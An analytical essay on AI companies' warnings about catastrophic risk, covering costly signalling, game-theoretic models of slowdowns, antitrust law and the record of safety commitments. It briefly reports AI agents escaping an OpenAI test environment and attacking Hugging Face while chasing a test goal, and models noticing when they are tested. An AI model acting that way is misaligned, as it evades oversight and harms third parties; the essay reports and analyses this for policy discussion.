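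Warnings also have downsides for the companies, and some of the best evidence comes from Newport's own essay. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new Mythos model was too good at hacking for public release. When it released versions with safeguards in June, the Trump administration put them on an export-control list, and Anthropic had to disable access for a time. Newport expects that reports about dangerous products may be used against their publishers in court. Nobody has added up the gains and losses, so it is hard to say whether companies benefit overall from frightening people.

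A warning may be true even if it serves the interests of the company that gives it. A company that sells fire doors has an interest in talking about fires, and a sensible customer checks how often buildings burn. The critics have interests too, since LeCun worked for a company that gave away open models and Sacks is a venture capitalist. The charge of self-interest also doesn't fit everyone who warns. In 2023 LeCun addressed his fear of concentrated control to the academics Hinton, Bengio and Russell, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. Their warnings may still help the big labs, but that would not show that the academics are dishonest.

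### "It takes the place of action"

The substitution charge is that warnings about a future catastrophe do more harm than silence would, because attention and political effort are limited and the warnings use up effort that would otherwise go to something better.

For many critics, the "something better" is addressing the harm AI already does. Whittaker listed job losses, copyright infringement and privacy violations. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote on Twitter that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, misinformation and the exploitation of natural resources. A milder analysis from Brookings acknowledges that superintelligence could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent harms first because researchers' resources are limited.

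Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, whose reply Schneier quotes with approval, inferred that most signatories of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was still some way off. If so, more urgent risks deserved more weight. That inference was fair in 2023, but it no longer fits signatories such as those of July 2026, who wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research.

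Hendrycks told Popular Science that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. That is hardly an argument, but researchers can test the premise that attention is limited. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't cover legislatures, which may have less room to deal with both.

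Whittaker makes another version of the charge, about what the speakers themselves could do. In 2023 Hinton, who had just left Google, said that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. She replied, in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, that speaking out after leaving may be easier but isn't more effective, because workers have more power when they stay and refuse together. She had helped organize Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. Thousands signed a letter, about a dozen resigned, and in June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

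Project Maven is good evidence for Whittaker's view of what moves a company, but it gives little support to the claim that signing letters replaces action, because the letter came before the action and helped the people who cared find each other. The employees' statement of July 2026 might yet do the same.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists who study when to believe a speaker with something to gain give mere talk more credit than the critics do. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Cheap talk is a message that the speaker loses nothing by sending, that commits the speaker to nothing, and that the listener cannot check.

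Suppose the danger from a technology is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An expert knows the number. The government doesn't, and it wants its precautions to match the danger exactly. The expert always wants precautions a little stronger than that, by a fixed amount called the bias. If the government believed whatever number the expert reported, the expert would exaggerate. The government knows this, so it can't rely on an exact number from the expert.

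Vaguer messages can still be credible. If the bias is 0.1, the expert can say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The government responds with the average of each range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". At a danger of exactly 0.3, the expert would like precautions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so the expert gains nothing by switching messages. Below 0.3 the expert prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high". As the bias grows, the messages become less informative, and once it reaches 0.25 the government learns nothing from them.

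A warning without a commitment can therefore convey rough information if the speaker and listener want similar things. LeCun and Sacks in effect claim that the companies' bias is large. That claim is harder to make about a retired professor, who shares most of the public's interest in staying alive. The model may also partly explain why so many experts could jointly say "this is serious" when few could agree on how serious.

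When interests are further apart, the speaker has to do something burdensome to be believed. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how a degree can help an employer pick out able workers even if the students learn nothing useful. The degree works as a signal if able people can earn it with less effort than others, so that only the able find it worth getting. Similarly, a burden that sincere and insincere speakers could bear equally easily would not show which kind of speaker had taken it on.

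Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They describe four ways a speaker can make a signal costly. The speaker can tie their own hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, sink a cost they will never recover, take on installment costs that continue for years, or accept a reducible cost up front and offset part of it later. One of the report's examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until other companies had released similar products, which they read as a costly signal of restraint.

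An example with invented numbers shows how much such signals reveal about a speaker's sincerity. Suppose a listener initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Suppose also that 90% of sincere people in the speaker's position would issue a warning, and that 60% of insincere ones would too, because warnings are good publicity. The probability that a speaker who issues a warning is sincere is then 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 0.60.

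Now suppose the speaker gives up a fortune, which 30% of sincere people and 2% of insincere people would do. Starting from a 0.60 probability that the speaker is sincere, the same formula gives 0.18 divided by 0.188, or about 0.96.

| What the listener sees | Sincere speakers who would do this | Insincere speakers who would do this | Probability that the speaker is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
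| A warning | 90% | 60% | 0.60 |
| A warning, then a costly act | 30% | 2% | 0.96 |
| A warning, then no costly act | 70% | 98% | 0.52 |

The percentages in the last two rows are for the second step only, and the calculation assumes that the warning and the act are independent for a given kind of speaker. Whittaker is right that quitting would be strong evidence of sincerity, but failing to quit is much weaker evidence of insincerity. In the bottom row, which matters most for the insincerity charge, not quitting lowers the listener's probability that the speaker is sincere only from 0.60 to 0.52, because most sincere people wouldn't quit either.

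A sincere speaker can also be mistaken. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real, and an expert would believe in it 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it were not. A listener who is certain that the expert's warning is sincere should then raise their estimate of the danger's probability from 20% to 33%. Raising it further would take better evidence about the danger itself, not more proof of sincerity.

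### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026, and his accusations against Anthropic and OpenAI reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before him. Forlini (2026) suggested in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the public was more ready to listen after the Hugging Face break-in.

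Coxon's resignation is close to a textbook costly signal, and it would be unreasonable to call it a marketing stunt. Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before their shares vest, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry, so he was probably also giving up a very good salary. He still had a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI equity, but he had just told 100 million people that OpenAI was acting irresponsibly.

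Two Anthropic employees then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan reports that Marks described current techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both men kept their jobs, so they lost less by posting than Coxon did. But admitting that the company has no plan seems unlikely to be an attempt to promote its shares.

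Coxon's critics mostly accepted that he was sincere but asked what evidence he had offered. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof of negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", since he had revealed nothing secret. Forlini, who collected these reactions, credited him for giving up his shares but wanted emails, examples of ignored warning signs, and some proposal for what to do.

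They are right on the facts. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. But he was predicting that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". Screenshots of past wrongdoing would support an allegation of misconduct, which he didn't make. Readers can assess his prediction without trusting him, because most of the evidence is public, including the summer's break-ins and the lack of a reliable way to align these systems. As an insider, he mainly added that models now notice when someone is testing them, which he described as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

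Coxon also proposed little. He urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions" but didn't say which. According to The Next Web, he argued that private companies should not decide alone to build such systems, which implies that someone else should have a say. Others soon made much more specific requests. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune (2026) reported. Within a week, Ruwitch and Martínez (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, described industry leaders as apparently ready to slow down after the security incidents and the resignation. Nobody can separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of the incidents.

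Newport's reaction was the angriest. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that Anthropic's staff had "declared that they have no interest in stopping", although neither of the posts he quotes contains such a declaration. His proposal is more useful. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and days of unsupervised running time, and that the companies could stop developing those with almost no loss of revenue. He doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent, but he gave lawmakers a more precise target than Coxon did.

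By quitting, Coxon met part of the test that Whittaker set for the 2023 signatories. He did less well by her other standard, because he left alone and a company with thousands of employees can replace one researcher. He may have done more by making it easier for Hubinger and Marks to speak, since they still work there.

### Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

Supporters of AI warnings often cite earlier successes. In *Statement on the Open Letter on AI*, Nell Watson explains why she signed the pause letter by pointing to treaties, including those on ozone, and to the restraints on genetic engineering. Scientists raised the alarm about both ozone depletion and genetic engineering, but only the geneticists had anything of their own to give up.

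In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried about making new germs by accident. Paul Berg of Stanford had already put off an experiment that would have moved genes from a monkey tumor virus into a common gut bacterium. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including several leaders of the field, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The deferral was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

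As far as anyone knows, researchers around the world complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with a system in which riskier experiments needed stronger containment and the most dangerous remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its federal funding, but private companies were free to ignore them.

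The letter combined a warning, a request and a commitment in a couple of pages. The commitment mattered because the signatories were competing with the people they addressed. If they had asked rivals to stop while continuing their own work, the rivals would have suspected a trick. It also helped that the field was small, the deferred experiments were a narrow part of it, and most of the money came from a few public agencies.

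Berg's group was sincere, and it was probably too worried. Later experiments suggested that the hazards were smaller than the group had feared, and from the late 1970s the National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines. The scientists could not have known this in 1974, so the delay may still have been sensible. But the public could not have judged how dangerous the bacteria were from the group's willingness to delay its own research.

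The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland could make no comparable commitment when they warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, because they produced none themselves. In June 1974 they argued in *Nature* that CFCs would rise to the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. They called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, and the industry fought them for years. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in the mid-1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful.

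The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which bound its members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In March 1988, six months after the signing, DuPont announced that it would leave the CFC business. Governments later tightened the treaty to require a full phase-out.

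The ozone case is a clear counterexample to the view that a warning is empty unless the speaker makes a sacrifice. Nobody asked Molina and Rowland to prove their sincerity by giving something up, and doing so would not have helped, because the argument was about chemistry. Their theory implied that chlorine compounds would be present at certain altitudes, and other scientists sent up instruments and found them. Manufacturers could also develop substitutes. Even with these advantages, the treaty came thirteen years after the paper.

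AI researchers outside the companies are in roughly the chemists' position. They need evidence that other people can check, and so far they have none as clear as chlorine in the stratosphere. The heads of the AI companies are much more like Berg's group. They control the work they are warning about and compete with the people they want to hold back, so their rivals have good reason to ask what work they will defer themselves.

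## Promises to slow down if others do

The heads of AI companies, when asked what work they will defer, usually answer that they would slow down if their rivals did, but that slowing down alone would achieve little. Dario Amodei gave this answer at Davos in January 2026, after saying he wished American companies had more time. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him that he could just slow down, he replied that he couldn't, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology, at a similar pace" and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.

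### "The others would carry on"

This argument assumes that a company's rivals are close behind, will keep going whatever it does, and are no more careful than it is. It also assumes that the danger comes from the race as a whole, so that one company's absence hardly reduces it. If all of that is true, a company that stops merely hands its place to someone else. Anthropic made a moderate form of the argument in its June 2026 essay. It wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, because it would change the front-runner without starting a wider deliberation. This implies that a pause by one lab would still accomplish something, but the essay doesn't estimate how much.

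The premise about the source of the danger is only partly true. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing, and if OpenAI had put off that test, competitors that kept going would not have caused the same break-in. A company that stops at least prevents the accidents it would have caused itself. The premise is stronger for a superintelligent system that nobody controls, since one careless developer would be enough to build it.

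There is little evidence on how rivals respond when one company moves first. Amodei made his September 2026 promise to open Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Within days, Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But giving evaluators desks and laptops costs a company much less than delaying a model.

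Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by contrast, concludes from the events of June that leading firms don't want to slow down voluntarily. Competitors kept launching products around the time of Anthropic's essay, and Anthropic released two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it. The conclusion seems right, but Anthropic didn't slow down first, so the episode is little evidence of how rivals would have responded if it had. One of the paper's examples, a new Google model, came out the day before the essay.

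If the leading developer slowed down, its rivals could in principle slow down too, because they learn from its products which methods work and their investors expect them to match each launch. But a rival could also see a chance to take first place and speed up.

Whether the leader has time to spare depends on who is in second place. Suppose the American companies are six months ahead of the Chinese ones. They could spend three of those months on safety work and still be three months ahead, so competition from China would limit how long a slowdown could last but would not rule one out. However, the American companies are also racing each other, and any company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others. Concern about Chinese competition therefore supports a joint American slowdown, up to the length of the American lead.

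Nobody knows exactly how long that lead is. In May 2025 Altman told Senator Ted Cruz that it was "not a huge amount of time", Fortune (2025) reported. He was also asking for regulation that "does not slow us down", so he had a reason to make the lead sound short. By July 2026 he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). Amodei's position also shifted, and in September he argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. But he was describing a speed limit that rival governments would also accept, which he thought would be harder to agree on than shared testing or a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

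### Two games about slowing down

If every company would slow down once the others did, they may all be racing only because they don't trust each other. But some may be racing because they want to win, and then trust won't help. Two small games illustrate the difference. In each, two companies choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are invented, and the only difference between the games is what a company gets by racing alone.

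| What the companies do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One slows down, the other races | 0 for the slower, 2 for the racer | 0 for the slower, 4 for the racer |

In the assurance game, suppose a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*. Slowing down then yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 1 + *p*, so slowing down is better once *p* exceeds one half. At 40%, slowing down yields 1.2 and racing 1.4, while at 60%, slowing down yields 1.8 and racing 1.6. A statement that raises the rival's confidence from 40% to 60% can therefore change the outcome without any law or penalty. The rival has to believe the statement, which is why costly signals matter.

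In the prisoner's dilemma, if a company's rival slows down with probability *p*, racing brings the company an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, while slowing down brings 3*p*. Racing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. Even a perfectly credible promise doesn't help, because a company that is sure its rival will slow down can race and collect 4 instead of 3. Slowing down is the better choice only if the chance of detection times the penalty for racing exceeds 1. The penalty must exceed 1.25 if inspectors catch 80% of cheats, and 4, the most a cheat could collect, if they catch 25%.

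A conditional promise can supply some of this penalty. If each company slows down only while the other does, a company that cheats earns 4 until its rival finds out and resumes racing, and 1 after that. If the payoffs build up evenly and the rival finds out after a fraction *f* of the planned pause, cheating earns 4*f* + (1 − *f*). This is less than the 3 earned by keeping the promise as long as *f* is below two-thirds. With AI, though, the gains may not build up evenly. A few months of secret recursive self-improvement might produce a lead that the honest company could never close, even by resuming the race.

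Which game the companies are in depends partly on whether they believe their own warnings. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled system would kill its makers too shouldn't put a high value on racing while others hold back. Executives who say they want to slow down but can't are in effect claiming that they are in the assurance game and that their rivals may not be.

### When a moratorium would serve a government's own interest

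Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that could build superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium say that each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper argues that whether racing is better depends on how bad a government thinks losing control of the system would be.

Each state either races or pauses. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm, *C*. The winner loses control 15% of the time if it raced, and never if it paused.

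Each state's chance of winning depends on two more parameters: Δ, the capability gap between the states, and σ, the uncertainty about the technology. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost, *B*, of 0.15/σ.

Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, pausing is in a state's own interest when

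*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

If the rival races, the condition is stricter:

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

The table gives these thresholds for an even race, in which *q* is one half.

| Assumptions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage, *W* = 0.7 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
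| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | *C* above 2.9 | *C* above 5.2 |

With the assumptions in the top row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6, which the paper calls "Preemption". If *C* is above 8.9, both pause without needing any assurance ("Safe Harmony"). Between those values, each does best by copying the other ("Trust"), as in the assurance game.

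An uneven race can lead to "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, it does best to pause once *C* exceeds about 1.4, even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, after which both pause. In this model, a leader with enough time to spare should slow down alone, although a rival may take advantage of it.

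These results depend on counting a catastrophe as worse than winning is good, which was not possible in an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The change seems reasonable if the catastrophe might be human extinction. Under the assumptions in the top row, a government that considered extinction ten times as bad as victory is good would pause even against an equally matched rival that kept racing.

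The model's definition of a pause is its weakest point. When both states "pause", one of them still wins the race to superintelligence, but does so safely. The leader with the 88% chance of winning still wins 62% of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. Under a real moratorium, nobody would reach superintelligence while it lasted. The model therefore describes very careful development, although Roussel and colleagues use it to defend a prohibition.

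The paper bases the 15% on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the danger of AI in general, not how much danger racing adds. The same number also sets how much speed a state gains by cutting corners, and there is no obvious reason why the two should match. The model has only two states, which choose only once and cannot cheat on an agreement. The paper acknowledges most of these simplifications and says that more players would probably leave less room for a moratorium.

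It is also too optimistic about governments. It argues that the perceived cost is rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the new national safety institutes. But the letters and polls show what signatories and the public think, not what governments think, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

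### Telling a promise from an excuse

A developer risks little by promising to stop if everyone else does when the others never will. A conditional promise is worth more when it names the counterparts, because a single holdout can defeat a promise that depends on "everyone". The condition should be something that outsiders can observe. DuPont's promise about CFCs, for example, left open who would judge whether the evidence of harm was "reputable". The promise should also include a date, since without one the developer can delay indefinitely without breaking it. The developer should already be preparing, so that it could slow down if the others agreed tomorrow.

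Some American states have passed laws that give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the states that have joined control a majority of electors. This is a good conditional promise because it is clear who else must act (other states), anyone can check the condition by counting electors, and the promise is already law, though it has no date.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal makes a weaker promise. Its statement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" is a hedged prediction about the company's own conduct, and it applies only once verification systems exist. The proposal doesn't name the other labs that would have to slow down, describing them only as "multiple well-resourced labs" in "multiple countries". It says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it specifies none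 of these and sets no date.

The best part of Anthropic's proposal is the preparation. The company promised to research systems that would let developers check that others had stopped, and to talk with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies in the following months. It also admitted how hard such checks are, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control.

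Fudan's analysts complained that Anthropic, three days after confidentially filing for a share sale, had offered only "a vague willingness to participate". The offer was vague, and their suspicion about its timing is understandable. Their complaint about the new models is weaker, because Anthropic had promised to slow down only if others did, and they hadn't. The same condition makes the promise convenient for Anthropic, which can release models as fast as it likes until others slow down. The company could make the promise more demanding by naming two rivals, a limit on training that a group such as METR could check, and a date by which it would adopt that limit if both rivals did.

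Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has become more specific about international cooperation over time. In February 2025 he said that cooperation "has to be international" but had no particular plan for it, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said, and described his dream of an international laboratory, modeled on the physics center CERN, for the last steps toward human-level AI. He added that it would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

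Supporters of AI safety applauded Hassabis's answer online. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (New Savanna, 2026) quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who pointed out that this was "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected the others to agree soon. Wright was right, but Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question on stage and could not reasonably have been expected to present a draft agreement.

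In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan for the United States to set up a standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices Wall Street brokers under government supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for safety tests up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass the tests to sell in the US. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped it would be working before the end of the year, and that he had spent months discussing it with the Trump administration, European officials and rival companies (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

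This plan has a timetable, an institution that could judge whether the condition has been met, and some preparation. But the level of danger that would trigger a slowdown has not been set, and Hassabis did not say what Google DeepMind would do if the government never created the body. The plan also starts with one country, whereas in January he thought a pause would be useless without worldwide agreement on minimum standards. He may have decided that an American body was the quickest way to begin.

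### The antitrust problem

American companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can legally slow down on its own, but if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get worse products for their money, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

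Amodei wrote in his September essay that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would act on safety without waiting for an exemption or new laws. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18 four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. They rely almost entirely on public statements, as *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explained. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance, and cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies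 knew the risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

Altman's statement is correct for much of what OpenAI might do. The company needs no exemption to delay its own model, admit evaluators or ask Congress for rules. Lehane (2026) did the last of these on September 9, calling for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A mutual limit on the pace of development carries much more legal risk, and Altman's confidence doesn't settle whether it would be legal. The public statements the plaintiffs quote show support for slowing down more clearly than agreement on any particular limit, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies restrained anything.

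Courts judge many agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. It is doubtful whether safety counts as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and defended the ban by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense because the legal test is how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for people. A shared method for testing AI models would probably be easier to defend than a cap on how fast they improve.

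Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* case might prevent the antitrust agencies from weighing safety against competition. That expert still preferred guidance to an act of Congress, because the agencies could withdraw guidance more easily.

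AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. Some senators nevertheless tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

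Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since companies might want permission to coordinate until regulation arrives. But his suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, because the companies could then decide for themselves how much to slow their competition.

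Antitrust law also makes specific promises riskier than vague ones. If Anthropic named OpenAI and Google, specified a limit on training and set a date, its promise would be far more credible, but it would also look much more like an offer to restrain trade. Companies that want to make such an offer could first ask the Justice Department for a review letter. A law that limited every developer's pace would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

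## What AI companies promised and what they did

A company can make promises about its own models without an antitrust waiver. AI companies have made many since 2023, and the record is now long enough to compare some of them with what the companies did.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure better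 than conduct, because a company with excellent security that it never described would also score zero.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies setting out the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twelve companies had published such a policy by the end of 2025. Each chose its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has reached them.

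### Policies that promise to stop at a threshold

These policies mostly work the same way. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a set level, the company can continue only if it has certain safeguards in place.

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. When announcing it, the company said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition.

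In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. According to *TIME*, the revised policy commits Anthropic to delay development only if its leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company also promised regular public risk reports and said it would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

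Anthropic thus turned a largely unconditional promise into a conditional one. Its reasons had some merit. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had reached a threshold, and no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. Withdrawing a promise openly is also more honest than breaking it quietly. But the 2023 promise was supposed to matter most when stopping would be expensive, and the company withdrew it as that time approached. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

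OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

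It is debatable whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face met that definition. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hundreds joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and their goal was only to do well on a test, so the case for "critical" is fairly strong. But a company that hosts AI models is not obviously a hardened target, and one successful intrusion doesn't show that the agents could break into many critical systems. Hugging Face was also able to contain the attack on its own.

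A "critical" finding would have stopped development until OpenAI specified new safeguards, however long that took. OpenAI instead paused training for two weeks. Under the framework, OpenAI's own leadership makes the finding.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, seven months after Anthropic weakened its policy. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

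That argument applies well to laboratory research but less well to institutions. The 2023 letter asked for time to write shared safety protocols and arrange outside audits, neither of which required more capable models. In autumn 2026, companies and governments were still trying to set up much the same arrangements.

Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, every frontier company admits permanent outside evaluators, who check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step.

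He cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. But those supervisors represent a state that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic may redact confidential information from them.

In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei outlined legislation and listed steps Anthropic was already taking. The most concrete was a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining its next model. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of data.) *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei called the waiting period experimental and a small first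 step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

| Proposal | What Anthropic does alone | What depends on rivals | What needs governments |
|---|---|---|---|
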